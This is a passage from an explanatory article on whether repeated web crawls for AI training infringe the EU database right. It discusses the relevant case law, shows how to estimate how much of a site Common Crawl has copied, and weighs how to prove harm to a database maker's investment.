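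In the fuel-price crawls, a year of copying adds only about 5% of the archive, so the total takes a little over two years to reach the 10% that the German court found insufficient. The maker has a better argument from the customs case. If the maker spends most of its money on collecting and checking new prices, a copyist who takes every change might be taking a substantial part, measured by investment.

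Under the Court's 2004 approach, the result depends mainly on how much of the database someone takes, and what they do with the copies has little effect. A developer that trains on old advertisements could therefore infringe even if no job seeker uses its model instead of the job board. Under the wider reading, the same developer would have a reasonable defence, while a service that copies live pages to answer users' questions would be more exposed. In search engine cases such as CV-Online, the Court has since moved partway towards considering commercial effects, but those cases concerned substantial parts.

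### Choosing the database to measure against

Many websites contain several collections, so the percentage copied depends on whether the assessor measures it against one collection or the whole site. A newspaper's site might hold 500,000 articles and a separate collection of 2,000 recipes that its staff gathered and tested. If a crawler copies 1,000 recipes, it has taken about 0.2% of the site but half of the recipes.

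The European Court of Justice addressed this in *Apis-Hristovich v Lakorda* (2009), a dispute between two Bulgarian publishers of legal databases. Apis sold legislation and case law as separate modules of a larger system. It accused former employees of copying from those modules to make competing ones for Lakorda.

The Court held that a national court must first ask whether the module would qualify for the database right by itself. If it would, the national court compares the amount taken from the module with the contents of that module. If it wouldn't, but the system as a whole is protected, the national court compares the total amount taken from all the modules with the contents of the whole system.

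The result for the newspaper depends on whether it invested substantially in gathering, checking or presenting the recipes, apart from its spending on the rest of the site. A separate menu heading isn't enough. Testing recipes that other people wrote might count as verification, while inventing new ones would be creation. The newspaper has a clear incentive to argue for the smaller collection, and it holds the accounts that could prove the separate investment. An assessor should therefore work out the share both for the whole site and for any section that looks like a database in its own right.

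Apis can also help a maker prove where the data came from. According to IPPT's digest, the Court took the view that a database's physical and technical characteristics can be evidence of copying if they reappear in another database. For example, a developer that said it collected vacancies from employers would have to explain why its corpus repeated the job board's own typing errors.

### How German courts have applied the rule

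The dentists' case contains the most useful German guidance on repeated takings. According to the headnotes, a copyist can infringe before it has taken a substantial part of a database. It is enough that the takings are directed at copying, distributing or publicly communicating all or a substantial part of the database, and would lead to that result if they continued.

The maker of a job board could therefore bring a claim after two or three monthly crawls, without waiting for the total to reach an unknown percentage. It would need evidence that each crawl collected new advertisements. The German wording also raises the question of aims again, since the takings must be "directed at" (*darauf gerichtet*) the result. A court could judge that from the pattern of the crawl or from the operator's intent, and an operator with no interest in any one site would prefer the test of intent.

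The same headnotes help sites whose users supply the contents. Outsiders entered the data into the dentists' database through an online form. The German court counted the cost of the software that captured and displayed these entries as investment in obtaining and presenting them. It also counted the cost of checking whether they were suitable for the database. A forum operator in Germany could use this to argue that its posting software and some of its moderators' work count towards protection, even if the moderators never check facts.

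Germany's Bundesgerichtshof decided another dispute, *Automobil-Onlinebörse*, in 2011. The operator of an online car market objected to software that let buyers search several such markets at once and repeat the searches automatically, but lost. Each buyer took only a small part of the database, and the court didn't add these takings together because the buyers weren't knowingly acting together. The court later cited the case for the rule that only people who commit an infringement themselves, through somebody else or jointly with others are liable as infringers (Bundesgerichtshof, 2012).

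If fifty unrelated developers each copy a different 2% of a job site, a German court would probably not treat them as having rebuilt the site together. But one company that runs fifty crawlers can't have each crawler's takings assessed separately. Neither can anyone who downloads and merges all fifty collections, because they have then copied every part themselves.

A recent German ruling involved a closer imitation. *Cologne Higher Regional Court confirms ban on integration of ARD media library* (Schmitz-Berndt, 2026) describes a private streaming platform that offered its own version of the online video library of ARD, the association of German public broadcasters. The platform included many of ARD's videos, played them in its own player and constantly updated its selection to match ARD's.

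The lower court had already banned the platform from taking over ARD's library without permission. In February 2026, the Cologne court extended the ban to the metadata, the information that goes with the videos. It found that the broadcasters had shown repeated and systematic copying of these data. The court held that free access and public funding were no defence, and that it didn't matter whether ARD used technical protection.

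As Schmitz-Berndt explains, the court accepted that European case law may allow people to use a database as a source of information, for example by linking to it or searching it. It did not accept that people may access the data to compare them with a competing database or to create a "clone".

The ruling came in proceedings for a preliminary injunction, and its facts differ greatly from those of a typical web crawl. A platform that tracks a whole library and keeps its copy up to date would probably infringe under either the Court's reading or the wider one, while a developer that saves a few hundred video descriptions along with millions of other pages has a much better case. But the ruling shows that a maker can object to the copying of short descriptive entries, which crawlers collect in large numbers, as well as of the works they describe.

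### Why pieces of many databases do not add up

Article 7(5) applies to each database separately, so the takings must come from one database and tend to rebuild that same database. If a crawl copies 50 entries from each of a million databases of 5,000 entries each, the operator has copied 50 million entries but only 1% of any one database. Nothing in the Article lets the million makers combine the takings from their databases into one infringement.

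Neither a large total of extracted material nor a database's small share of the corpus is much help in deciding whether the corpus infringes. A specialist glossary of 2,000 entries might supply fewer than one in a million pages of a training corpus, but if the crawler saved every entry, it has copied the whole glossary. The glossary's maker can rely on Article 7(1) if it made a substantial investment.

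When a crawler limits the number of pages it takes from each site, it can copy a larger share of a small database than of a large one. With a limit of 5,000 pages per site, a single run can take only 5% of a job board with 100,000 advertisements on separate pages, but all of a glossary that fits within the limit. The share copied from the job board can also rise over several runs. An auditor who checks only the sites that supplied the most pages could miss the databases that the crawler copied most completely.

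## Measuring how much of a site repeated crawls have copied

Coverage is the share of records copied at least once, and whether many small takings add up to a substantial part depends on it. A formula gives a rough estimate of coverage if nobody kept a list of the copied pages. Common Crawl publishes such lists, so an auditor can count the pages in its snapshots instead.

### The formula for a site that doesn't change

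Let p be the share of a site's records that one snapshot takes, and k the number of snapshots. Suppose that the site stays the same and that each snapshot is an independent random sample of it. A given record then has a chance of 1 − p of escaping one snapshot, and (1 − p)^k of escaping all of them. The expected coverage is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a crawler saves 4,000 of a job site's 200,000 listings in each snapshot, p is 2%. After 12 snapshots, a listing has a 78% chance of never having been saved (0.98^12), so coverage is about 22%. Coverage reaches 62% after 48 snapshots and 86% after 96. It passes 10%, the share that Germany's Federal Court of Justice found insufficient, in the sixth snapshot.

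Coverage grows more slowly than the number of copies because a growing share of the crawler's requests are for listings it already has. The 96 snapshots contain 384,000 copies, almost twice the number of listings on the site, but lack 14% of the listings.

The answer changes a lot if the snapshots are not random samples. The table shows how much of the same site four kinds of crawler cover. Each crawler saves 4,000 listings per snapshot for as long as its rule allows.

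| Snapshots | Same 4,000 listings every time | 2,000 fixed listings and 2,000 random ones | 4,000 random listings | Only listings it doesn't have yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2% | 12% | 22% | 24% |
| 48 | 2% | 39% | 62% | 96% |
| 96 | 2% | 63% | 86% | 100% |

A crawler might copy the same listings in every snapshot because many other pages link to them. If those listings make up half of each snapshot, coverage after 96 snapshots is 63%. But a crawler that avoids listings it already has will copy the whole site by the fiftieth snapshot. An operator therefore can't present the formula's result as the worst case.

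### Where Common Crawl falls between these cases

Common Crawl collected 2.20 billion pages for its latest snapshot between 6 and 19 November 2026 (*November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). The pages came from 34.2 million registered domains (names such as example.com, together with all their subdomains), an average of about 64 pages per domain. About 35% of the pages had addresses that Common Crawl had never visited.

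That share was 38% in Common Crawl's *October 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), 27% in Common Crawl's *September 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) and 23% in Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). Common Crawl as a whole therefore fetches a mix of new pages and pages it has already copied. For a single site, the pages fetched can still be almost all new or almost all repeats, because some sites, such as news sites, publish new addresses every day and others, such as dictionaries, hardly ever do.

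The average of 64 pages per domain is also a poor guide to how many pages a crawl captures from any one site. In the December 2025 crawl, Common Crawl captured 536,457 pages from the Russian job site hh.ru, 185,689 from the job site talent.com and 143,321 from the online dictionary dict.cc. These totals cover whole domains and include pages that aren't job listings or dictionary entries. Even so, one snapshot can evidently contain far more than 4,000 pages from a job site.

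Many other sites don't appear at all. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), a study of how websites opt out of AI training, took its lists of domains from the crawls of July to September 2026. The lists covered 13.4% of registered domains in Germany's .de zone and 22.7% in the Czech .cz zone. Coverage of Poland's .pl zone was 31.0% after the researchers added domains from nine earlier crawls and from links.

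Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, put the coverage of a single Common Crawl snapshot much higher, at about 78% of domains. The figures don't conflict, because the 78% is a share of the domains the crawler could reach under its own rules, not of all registered domains. A domain also counts as covered if the crawler fetched anything from it, so the figure doesn't mean that a snapshot holds 78% of a typical site.

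In the same paper, Paris and his co-authors, who work for Common Crawl, estimated that about 40% of these domains appear in every crawl and the rest in only some. An auditor who uses the formula should therefore set k to the number of snapshots that contain the site, which can be well below the number that the compiler merged.

Common Crawl (2026) has explained why its latest snapshot can badly understate how much of a site it holds. When its crawler detects that a page rarely or never changes, it visits that page less and less often and fetches new and fast-changing pages instead. For a dictionary with stable entries, this could push coverage above what the formula predicts. The crawler's internal database keeps a running total of pages fetched from each site, and a test version of a public index now includes that total.

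Common Crawl also publishes the overlap between its monthly crawls, measured as Jaccard similarity, the number of items in both crawls divided by the number in either. Common Crawl notes that the overlaps in page content are about as small as the 1% error in its estimates. The crawls may still copy many of the same records, because Common Crawl compares content by digest, a short code computed from the page, and even a new date in the footer changes the code. An unchanged job advertisement would count as new content every month if the list of "similar jobs" next to it kept changing.

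### Counting records in the crawl index

For a particular site, counting the records is better than relying on the formula or on averages. *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets* describes an index with one row per crawled page, which includes the host, the result of the request and a pointer to the saved copy. Anyone can query the index in SQL, a common database language, without downloading the pages. The count takes five steps.

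1. Decide what counts as a record, and find the addresses that hold records. On a job site, they might all begin with "/jobs/" and end in a number.
2. List the snapshots that the compiler merged.
3. Search the index of each snapshot for successful requests to those addresses.
4. Reduce each address to the record's own number, so that two addresses for one listing count once.
5. Count the different record numbers over all the snapshots, and divide by the number of records on the site.

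Skipping the fourth step or counting captures instead of addresses can inflate the result. In December 2025, Common Crawl made 138,502 captures from victoriassecret.com, but they came from only 80,891 different addresses.

In the first step, the auditor also determines whether to measure the whole site or one section of it, since a section can itself be a protected database. Totals for a registered domain are usually too coarse for this. The figure for hh.ru, for instance, combines 2,698 hosts.

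*Data Scout* (2026), a study of crawling for specialist training text, shows how much the parts of a domain can differ in relevance. In one experiment, the crawler started from 82 chosen subdomains but could also visit the rest of each registered domain. Of the pages inside the chosen subdomains, 28.5% met the study's relevance threshold, compared with 1.33% of the pages outside them. The study found that Common Crawl had recorded 97% of the hostnames examined but hadn't crawled them deeply enough to reach the specialist pages. An auditor who finds a host in the index still has to check which of its pages the index includes.

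Some pages hold several records, or only part of one. A page of search results might give the title, employer and salary for 20 jobs without the full text of any advertisement. A crawler that saves 200 such pages has copied some details from up to 4,000 advertisements, but the count above would include none of them. The simplest solution is to report two figures, one for complete records and one for records copied at least in part.

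Common Crawl also cuts off files above a size limit, which was 1 MiB (about a million characters of plain English text) until March 2025, when it rose to 5 MiB. This rarely affects a job advertisement, but if a public register puts all its entries in one 20 MiB file, the saved copy would be missing about three quarters of them even under the higher limit. The index would still have a row for that file, so the auditor needs to open the saved copy to see how much was copied.

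### Finding out how many records the site has

The easiest source for the total is the site's sitemap, a file that lists its pages for search engines and other crawlers. Common Crawl warns that only some sitemaps are accurate. An auditor can test a sitemap by finding a few hundred listings through the site's own search and checking how many the sitemap includes. A current sitemap doesn't show how large the site was in earlier years, so for older snapshots the auditor needs sitemaps from a web archive.

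With a good sitemap, the auditor can also estimate coverage more quickly by drawing 400 listings from it at random and looking up each one in the index of every snapshot used. If 248 of them appear in at least one snapshot, coverage of the listings now online is about 62%, give or take five percentage points. This method works however the crawler chose its pages, so it doesn't depend on the formula's assumptions.

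If a site has no usable sitemap, the overlap between two snapshots gives a rough estimate of its size. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many of the next catch are marked. If two random snapshots of 4,000 listings each have 80 in common, the second contains 2% of the listings in the first and presumably 2% of the whole site, so the site has about 200,000 listings.

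This method badly underestimates the size of a site if the crawler collects some pages more often than others. If each snapshot contained the same 2,000 fixed listings and 2,000 random ones, two snapshots would share about 2,020, and the same calculation would put the site at only 7,900 listings. The auditor would then think that a single snapshot had copied half the site, when it had copied 2%.

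Listings that disappear between snapshots cause the opposite error. If the site replaces half its listings every month, consecutive monthly snapshots share only 40 listings on average, which would suggest a site of 400,000 listings. Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026), in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections*, correct for this by comparing snapshots taken different lengths of time apart. In the example, snapshots one month apart share 40 listings, two months apart 20 and three months apart 10. Extending this pattern back to a gap of zero gives 80 shared listings, from which the correct site size can be calculated.

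They tested the method on 15 crawls of German university websites between 2013 and 2021. Each crawl stopped after about 100 million records. They estimated that a crawl captured 46% of the addresses within its reach, and that 27% of addresses disappeared each year. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* applied a slightly different model, which allowed for a small core of permanent pages, to the crawls from 2013 to 2019. It estimated that a crawl captured about 51% of the remaining pages.

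The two estimates are reasonably close, but they are based on millions of shared addresses. An estimate for one job site might be based on only 10 or 20 shared listings, and a few more or fewer would change it considerably. The method also tracks addresses, not content, so it misses new listings that reuse old addresses.

### When listings expire

Expiring listings also make it unclear what to measure the copies against. Suppose the job site always has 200,000 listings online but replaces half of them between one snapshot and the next. The average listing is online for two snapshots, so a crawler that takes a random 2% each time has about a 4% chance of ever copying it. Paris and his co-authors give a version of the coverage formula that allows for such turnover, and the table uses it.

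| What the auditor measures | After 12 snapshots | After 96 snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| Different listings copied | 47,000 | 377,000 |
| As a share of the 200,000 online at any one time | 24% | 188% |
| As a share of all listings published so far | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| Share of the listings now online that the crawler has copied | 3.9% | 3.9% |

The 188% doesn't measure coverage, because it divides everything the crawler has ever copied by what the site holds on one day, and most of the copied listings are no longer on the site. A database maker might still argue for the 24%, since the test for a substantial part by volume compares the amount taken with the size of the database, but these copies wouldn't rebuild the site as it stood on any date. It seems more accurate to count copies and listings over the same period, which gives about 4% on either basis.

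If a site keeps its expired listings online, its database grows every month and the crawler gets more chances to copy each listing. The auditor should then count every listing available on the site, including those for jobs that are no longer open.

Rapid turnover therefore helps the operator of a general crawler, because most listings disappear before the crawler reaches them. It helps much less if the operator fetches new listings every day, because that operator could copy nearly all of them. Coverage would then be close to 100% on any sensible measure.

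### How filtering changes the compiler's share

Suppose the crawl archive holds 86% of the 200,000 listings after 96 snapshots, and the compiler's filter keeps one listing in ten regardless of when the crawler copied it. The corpus then holds about 8.6% of the listings.

This assumes that the filter treats every copy of a listing the same way. A filter that selects for quality based on the text mostly does. If the compiler keeps a random tenth of all the copies, a listing that appears in several snapshots has several chances of being kept. Each snapshot then contributes 0.2% of the site, and the corpus ends up with about 17% of the listings, twice as many as before.

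The 8.6% measures only what is in the finished corpus, which is what a developer receives by downloading it. The compiler may have copied more. If it first copied all 96 snapshots to its own machines and filtered them there, it transferred 86% of the listings, even if it deleted most of them an hour later.

The figure of 96 snapshots is realistic. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens made from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Its compilers removed near-duplicates within each snapshot but not across snapshots, so a listing that passed their filters could appear in the corpus up to 96 times.

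Duplicates can make up most of the text in a crawled corpus. *Primus* (2025), a project that collected cybersecurity text, took 1.21 billion tokens from FineWeb and had 0.23 billion left after removing duplicates. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) reports that an estimated 1.1 trillion of the 5.4 trillion tokens in FineWebEdu-2 are unique, as are 1.0 trillion of the 3.8 trillion in DCLM. An auditor who counts rows rather than distinct records in such a corpus could overstate coverage about fivefold.

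Removing near-duplicates can lower coverage because two different records may look almost the same, whereas removing exact duplicates leaves one copy of each record. Suppose two 100-word advertisements for nurses differ only in the town's name, a single word. If software compares their five-word sequences, they share 91 out of 101, a similarity of 0.90. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) used a threshold of 0.7 to remove near-duplicates from each of 101 snapshots. At that threshold, the software would very probably delete one of the two advertisements, though they are separate records in the job site's database.

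*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) notes that near-duplicate removal is especially good at finding templated documents, such as licences in which only the names differ. Much of a typical database is templated pages, so it may remove a larger share of a job board or a public register than of a newspaper.

Removing duplicates can also hide when the copying took place. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a corpus that kept only the most recent copy of each page. Less than 40% of the pages collected before February 2023 remained, and less than 20% of those from around 2020. Someone who looked only at the finished corpus would think most of the copying was recent. The crawl index still has the earlier dates, which matter if the site's protection began or ended between crawls.

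### What a coverage figure cannot show

Coverage measures the volume of the copied records, not the investment in them. Suppose that employers' computers automatically send the job site 180,000 of its listings, while staff find the other 20,000 by telephone and check each one. A corpus with 8.6% of the site holds 17,200 listings. If these all came from the automatic feeds, they account for very little of the site's spending, but if staff found them all, they make up 86% of the site's most expensive listings.

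Crawls aren't random samples, so they may not contain both kinds in proportion. Common Crawl's ranking favours sites that are well connected by links, and within a site a crawler finds some pages more easily than others. The listings that staff checked by hand might be on the front page or several clicks away.

An auditor can compare the copied records with the rest of the site by section, age or level of detail, which may hint at how much the maker spent on the copied records. But the crawl index and sitemap contain no cost information, and even the maker's accounts may not break down its spending in that much detail.

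## Judging whether the crawl harms the maker's investment

A crawler can copy most of a job site without costing the site any money, as long as employers keep paying for advertisements and job seekers keep visiting. The lack of financial loss can decide the case after CV-Online, in which the European Court of Justice held that the copying can be prohibited only if it puts the maker's investment at risk. The Court had found such a risk much more readily in a 2013 dispute over second-hand car advertisements.

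### The search engine for second-hand cars

AutoTrack, a Dutch website owned by Wegener, listed up to 200,000 second-hand cars, about 40,000 of which no other site advertised. Innoweb ran GasPedaal, a meta search engine, which searches other sites through their own search forms. When a user asked for a red estate car under a certain price, GasPedaal translated the query for the forms of AutoTrack and other car sites, merged duplicate advertisements and showed a single list.

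GasPedaal ran about 100,000 searches a day on AutoTrack, according to the judgment reprinted in EU Law Radar's *Case C-202/12, Innoweb*. Each user saw only a few of the advertisements, so the Dutch court asked whether Article 7(5) applied. The European Court of Justice decided the case under Article 7(1) instead. It held that GasPedaal made the whole database available because users could search all of it, however few results each saw.

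The Court described several ways AutoTrack could lose income. Users of GasPedaal skipped AutoTrack's homepage and search form, where it displayed advertising. Advertisers might then move their spending to GasPedaal. Car owners might stop listing on more than one site, since GasPedaal would find their car anyway. Each site would then become smaller and less attractive.

GasPedaal linked to the original advertisements, but the Court held that this didn't remove the risk, because a user could reject a car after reading the summary or click through to a different site that listed the same car. The Court considered GasPedaal close to a "parasitical competing product".

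Nobody had shown that AutoTrack lost any of this income. The Court reasoned from what users, advertisers and sellers might do. The legal scholar Martin Husovec found this puzzling in his blog post on the ruling, *Meta Search Engines Likely to Infringe Database Right by Data Scraping* (husovec.eu). He saw little difference between GasPedaal and a site that compares air fares, and he thought the Court should have weighed the benefit to users of a shorter search. He also suggested that comparison sites may help small competitors even if they annoy large ones.

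### How CV-Online made harm a condition

Melons let its users search a copy of the sites it covered, which it regularly updated on its own server. Unlike GasPedaal, it didn't use the sites' own search forms. The job details in its results came from labels that CV-Online had put in its pages to help search engines.

The European Court of Justice considered the effect similar, because users could again search the entire database by a route its maker had not provided. Melons therefore extracted and re-utilised the contents. But the Court added a second step, telling the Latvian court to check whether this endangered the recovery of CV-Online's investment through the normal operation of its database. *CV-Online Latvia*, a comment by the law firm Bird & Bird, says this turned what had looked like a sufficient condition for infringement into a necessary one.

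The Court wanted a fair balance between makers' need to recover their investment and the interest of users and competitors in accessing the information and building new products from it. It recognised that aggregators help people by letting them search several sites at once and compare offers and prices more easily, but its main criterion was the risk to the investment.

The judgment is inconsistent about how much harm the maker must show. One paragraph requires that the copying "have the effect of depriving" the maker of income, and another refers to "significant detriment". The formal answer requires only a risk to the possibility of recovering the investment. A maker can therefore probably sue before losing any money, but it needs a credible account of how the loss would happen.

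It is also unclear how far benefits to the public can excuse a harmful service. In *Sui Generis Database Protection 2.0*, Derclaye and Husovec sorted cases by the risk to the investment and the gain to society. They expected infringement wherever the risk is high and none wherever it is low, regardless of the gain, so the gain can matter only between those extremes. Their example of high risk and high gain is Parkster, a Swedish case about a parking service aggregator that handled everything in its own app and so put itself between the sellers and their customers. The court found infringement, and Derclaye and Husovec agreed.

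Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Access to information and competition concerns enter the sui generis right’s infringement* notes that the balance could also let courts consider freedom of expression and information. That might help a journalist who analyses a database, but an AI developer whose product takes away a site's income is in a weaker position, however useful the product is.

Competition law can limit the right further. In his opinion for the European Court of Justice, Advocate General Szpunar noted that CV-Online welcomed Google's indexing but objected when Melons, a specialised rival, did the same. CV-Online also ran its own job-advertisement aggregator, Visidarbi. Szpunar thought that using the right to keep Melons out of that market could be an abuse of a dominant position, and that a court might then refuse protection altogether. The Court said only that competition law continues to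 apply. A large job site could face the same objection if it launched its own AI assistant and sued the makers of rival ones.

### Who has to prove harm, and how

The maker bears the burden of proof. Derclaye and Husovec read the judgment as requiring evidence of significant detriment to the investment, or of a risk of it, and thought this might be harder to provide than evidence of the copying.

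CV-Online's claim shows the difficulty. The company argued that the price it could charge employers depended on its visitor numbers, which services like Melons were reducing. Szpunar called this hypothetical and asked for firm evidence. He added that job seekers still had to visit CV-Online to read the full advertisement and apply.

The case then went back to the Riga Regional Court, which dismissed the claim in 2022. The Supreme Court of Latvia's *Būtisks ieguldījums datubāzes satura iegūšanā, pārbaudē un noformēšanā* (2024), a judgment in CV-Online's later appeal, sets out the reasons. CV-Online had shown that about 4.5% of its visitors came from Melons and that they behaved differently from others, for example by leaving sooner. The Riga court found no proven link between this traffic and CV-Online's profits. Visitors who left quickly might have found what they wanted. Employers also paid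 a fixed fee to post an advertisement, however many people read it.

Fixed fees don't rule out a loss, because an employer that has already paid may refuse to pay as much next year if fewer people apply. To prove this loss, a site needs records of renewals and prices as well as visits.

The Supreme Court said that not every negative effect on a maker's income justifies a ban. A court must assess the effect and weigh it against the legitimate interests of users and competitors. The Supreme Court was more generous about what counts as investment, including the cost of software that lets others enter data and the cost of telling potential users about the database. Job sites in Latvia may therefore find it easier to prove their investment than to prove harm to it.

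Lithuanian courts have also asked for proof. Autoplius, a site that sells advertising space, objected when carVertical used its public data in vehicle history reports. According to Walless' *carVertical court victory*, the Vilnius District Court wanted reasonable proof of harm and did not accept a possible minor decline in revenue as enough. Walless' *carVertical win* reports that the Court of Appeal also ruled for carVertical, noting that the two firms operated in different markets. Walless represented carVertical, so these summaries may make the rulings sound broader than they are.

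The Cologne court rejected public funding as a defence in the dispute over ARD's video library, although Derclaye and Husovec doubt that a government can easily show harm to an investment that taxpayers have already covered. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that public funding rules out harm to a public broadcaster's or agency's investment.

A fall in traffic is weak evidence unless the maker can separate the effect of the copying from other causes. Suppose a job site's visits drop by 20% in the year after a chatbot starts using its listings, while visits to similar sites whose listings the chatbot doesn't use drop by 17%. The copying then explains perhaps three percentage points of the drop. The rest may come from a shortage of vacancies, or from people switching to chatbots regardless of which sites the chatbots use. The maker would still have to show that losing 3% of its visits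 threatens its income.

### Whether the same test applies to small takings

The formal answer in CV-Online covers only Article 7(1) and (2), and only search engines that copy all or a substantial part of a database. Article 7(5) describes harm in its own terms, as conflict with normal exploitation or unreasonable prejudice to the maker.

In Innoweb, the Dutch court asked whether a maker must also prove one of these harms when many small takings together make a substantial part available to the public, or whether a court can assume that the investment has been harmed. EU Law Radar's reprint shows that the European Court of Justice found it unnecessary to answer once it had decided the case under Article 7(1).

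The horse-racing ruling also leaves open whether rebuilding always causes harm. As 5RB's summary shows, the Court inferred that there was no harm because there was no rebuilding, so it didn't have to decide that question.

The main argument for applying the CV-Online test is consistency. If a developer copies 60% of a job site in one day, the maker must show a risk to its investment. It would be strange to drop that requirement because the developer spread the same copying over a year. The Court has also said that the concept of re-utilisation must fit Article 7 as a whole, and in CV-Online it described both extraction and re-utilisation as acts that deprive the maker of revenue.

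Szpunar's wording also supports this argument. He proposed to protect the recovery of the investment "by the normal exploitation of the database", which is almost the language of Article 7(5). The English version of the judgment uses "normal operation", but the idea is the same.

The argument against requiring harm under Article 7(1) is that the EU legislature wrote conditions about harm into Article 7(5) but left them out of Article 7(1). Synodinou (2021), in *Search engines and databases in the search for a balance*, observed that Szpunar derived his harm condition from the purpose of the right, whereas "substantial investment" and "substantial part" are in the text. She expected his condition to weaken database makers considerably. A maker could argue that courts have no reason to add an unwritten condition to a paragraph that already has written ones.

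A maker might also prefer the written conditions because "legitimate interests" sounds broader than recovering an investment. The phrase could cover selling the data to new kinds of customer, or stopping others from showing outdated entries under the maker's name.

The consistency argument seems stronger, mainly because in 2004 the Court had already tied both conditions in Article 7(5) to serious harm to the investment. High coverage alone is therefore probably not enough for a claim. It is less certain whether a court should also weigh other people's interests, because the word "unreasonably" supports doing so but "conflict with a normal exploitation" does not.

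### Four uses of the same listings

Suppose a developer's monthly crawls have copied most of a job site's listings. The site earns most of its income from employers' fees and some from advertising. It also sells a salary guide and files of old listings for research. Whether the developer has harmed the site's investment depends on what it does with the copies.

| Use of the listings | Income at risk | How the site would lose it | Can the site prove harm? |
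|---|---|---|---|
| An archive that nobody browses | Almost none | Somebody later publishes the archive or builds a service from it | Unlikely |
| A training corpus | Sales of old listings | Buyers get the listings from the corpus | Possibly, if the corpus is public |
| A model that has absorbed general patterns | Sales of the salary guide | People ask the model instead | Difficult |
| A chatbot that answers from live listings | Employers' fees and advertising | Job seekers stop visiting, and employers then pay less or leave | Probably, if users no longer need the site |

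A court would probably want signs that the developer plans to use the archive. The site could object that the Court requires only a risk, and that the developer may find a use for the archive later. But if that were enough, every stored copy would meet the condition, which would make it pointless.

The harm also depends on who can access the archive. A competitor of the site can download Common Crawl's snapshots, for example. Expired job advertisements are of little use to a rival job board, but a rival dictionary could publish ten-year-old definitions and take visitors from the original.

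Job seekers are unlikely to use a training corpus instead of a job site, but an economist who studies wages might use one to find old advertisements. If the site sells its old listings for €20,000 a year and a compiler publishes most of them, the economist could get them for free. The site could lose that sale even if nobody trained a model on the corpus. The loss may be small, because a corpus with missing dates and discarded layout is a poor replacement for a clean file. The site would need evidence that customers had switched or were about to.

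Derclaye and Husovec wrote that text and data mining generally causes no detriment to the maker's investment, let alone a significant one. They suggested that CV-Online might make the exceptions for text and data mining redundant. They wrote this around the start of 2022, before chatbots trained on web text came into wide use. Their view still seems right for copying done only for analysis, but it doesn't settle whether a product harms the maker's investment when it answers questions people used to bring to the site.

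A model that has learned general patterns can estimate a nurse's salary without storing a list of current vacancies, and it may well take customers from the site's salary guide. But the Court's condition concerns harm caused by the extraction or re-utilisation. Many other pages mention nurses' pay, so the model might give the same estimate even if the developer had left this site out. In that case, the site's loss would come from competition rather than from the copying.

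This reasoning can disadvantage makers as a group. If 500 job sites supplied the salary data, the developer can tell each site that the other 499 would have been enough, even though training the model required data from most of the sites. The sites also have no obvious way to combine their losses under Article 7(5).

The maker of a specialist glossary has a better chance, because it may be the only source for some terms. The developer could train two small models, one with the glossary and one without, and compare their answers. If only the model trained on the glossary can explain the terms, the copying probably caused at least some of the glossary's loss of readers.

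Whether the chatbot harms the site's investment depends largely on how much it tells the user. If it gives a job title, an employer and a link, it resembles Melons, because users still go to the site to read the full advertisement and apply. If it shows the whole advertisement and submits the application, it resembles the parking app. The site then immediately loses page views and advertising revenue, and its fees from employers may fall later, when they notice that applicants no longer come through the site.

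A chatbot that passes each question to the site's own search form in real time resembles GasPedaal. The maker could then rely on Article 7(1) without adding up small takings, because users can reach the entire database through the chatbot. In its formal answer in Innoweb, the Court also mentioned a search form with much the same functions as the original and a similar order of results, which a chatbot may lack. But the Court still found re-utilisation by Melons, which had its own form and didn't search in real time. The developer would do better to argue that the chatbot sends the site enough visitors to protect its income.

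### Whether a lost licence fee counts as harm

The easiest loss for a maker to point to, whether from the archive, the corpus or the trained model, is a fee that the developer never paid. Bird & Bird predicted that a user who takes data for a new purpose would argue that the maker keeps its existing market, and that the maker would reply that it may want to serve the new market itself or sell licences to others.

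The maker's reply can be circular. The maker has lost a fee only if the copying infringes, because a developer who may lawfully copy the listings without permission owes nothing. Under CV-Online, however, the copying infringes only if it causes harm. A maker can claim a missing fee after any unlicensed copying, so if that alone proved harm, every maker would meet the condition.

The Court's decisions give some support to this objection. Innoweb paid AutoTrack nothing, but the Court looked for harm in the advertising that AutoTrack might lose, not in the missing payment. In the horse-racing case, the British Horseracing Board (BHB) already charged outside users for its data, and the Court still found no conflict with normal exploitation. This second example is weaker because the BHB's spending on those data didn't count as investment.

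The objection doesn't cover every licence, because some buyers pay for more than permission. Suppose a developer pays a job site €300,000 a year for a daily feed of corrected listings, including some that a crawler can't reach. If the developer cancels the contract because its crawler now collects nearly the same material, the site loses a sale it had made in the ordinary course of business. The site exploits its database partly by selling such feeds, and it can prove the loss without first assuming that the crawl was illegal.

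If the developer instead pays €50,000 for a promise not to sue over pages it has already copied, the payment shows that the developer feared a claim, but not that the copying harmed the investment. Many contracts will combine the two, so a court would have to look at what the site delivers.

A market for training data can therefore be part of a database's normal exploitation, but the maker should show that buyers would pay even if copying from the open web were lawful. Contracts, renewal records and a list of what the feed adds to the public pages would help. A licence between a newspaper and an AI company is weak evidence of demand for a job site's listings.

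The size of the lost fee relative to the maker's income also matters. If the site takes €10 million a year from employers, a lost fee of €50,000 is half a percent of that, which hardly endangers the recovery of its investment. For a dictionary whose advertising income has collapsed, the same €50,000 might pay for most of the editing. It is unclear whether a court would consider only the fee that one developer avoided or the combined loss if every developer did the same. The combined loss better reflects the danger to the dictionary, but the claim is against one developer for its own copying.

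A maker that can't prove harm may still have a claim in contract. Bird & Bird point out that copying that poses no risk to the investment can breach a site's terms of use, depending on the governing law and whether the crawler's operator agreed to the terms. Article 15's limit on such terms still applies.

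## Checking whether the text and data mining exceptions excuse the crawl

A crawl that rebuilds much of a database and threatens the maker's investment can still be lawful if an exception covers it. *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires member states to provide two exceptions for text and data mining, which is the automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 covers mining for scientific research, and Article 4 is open to anyone.

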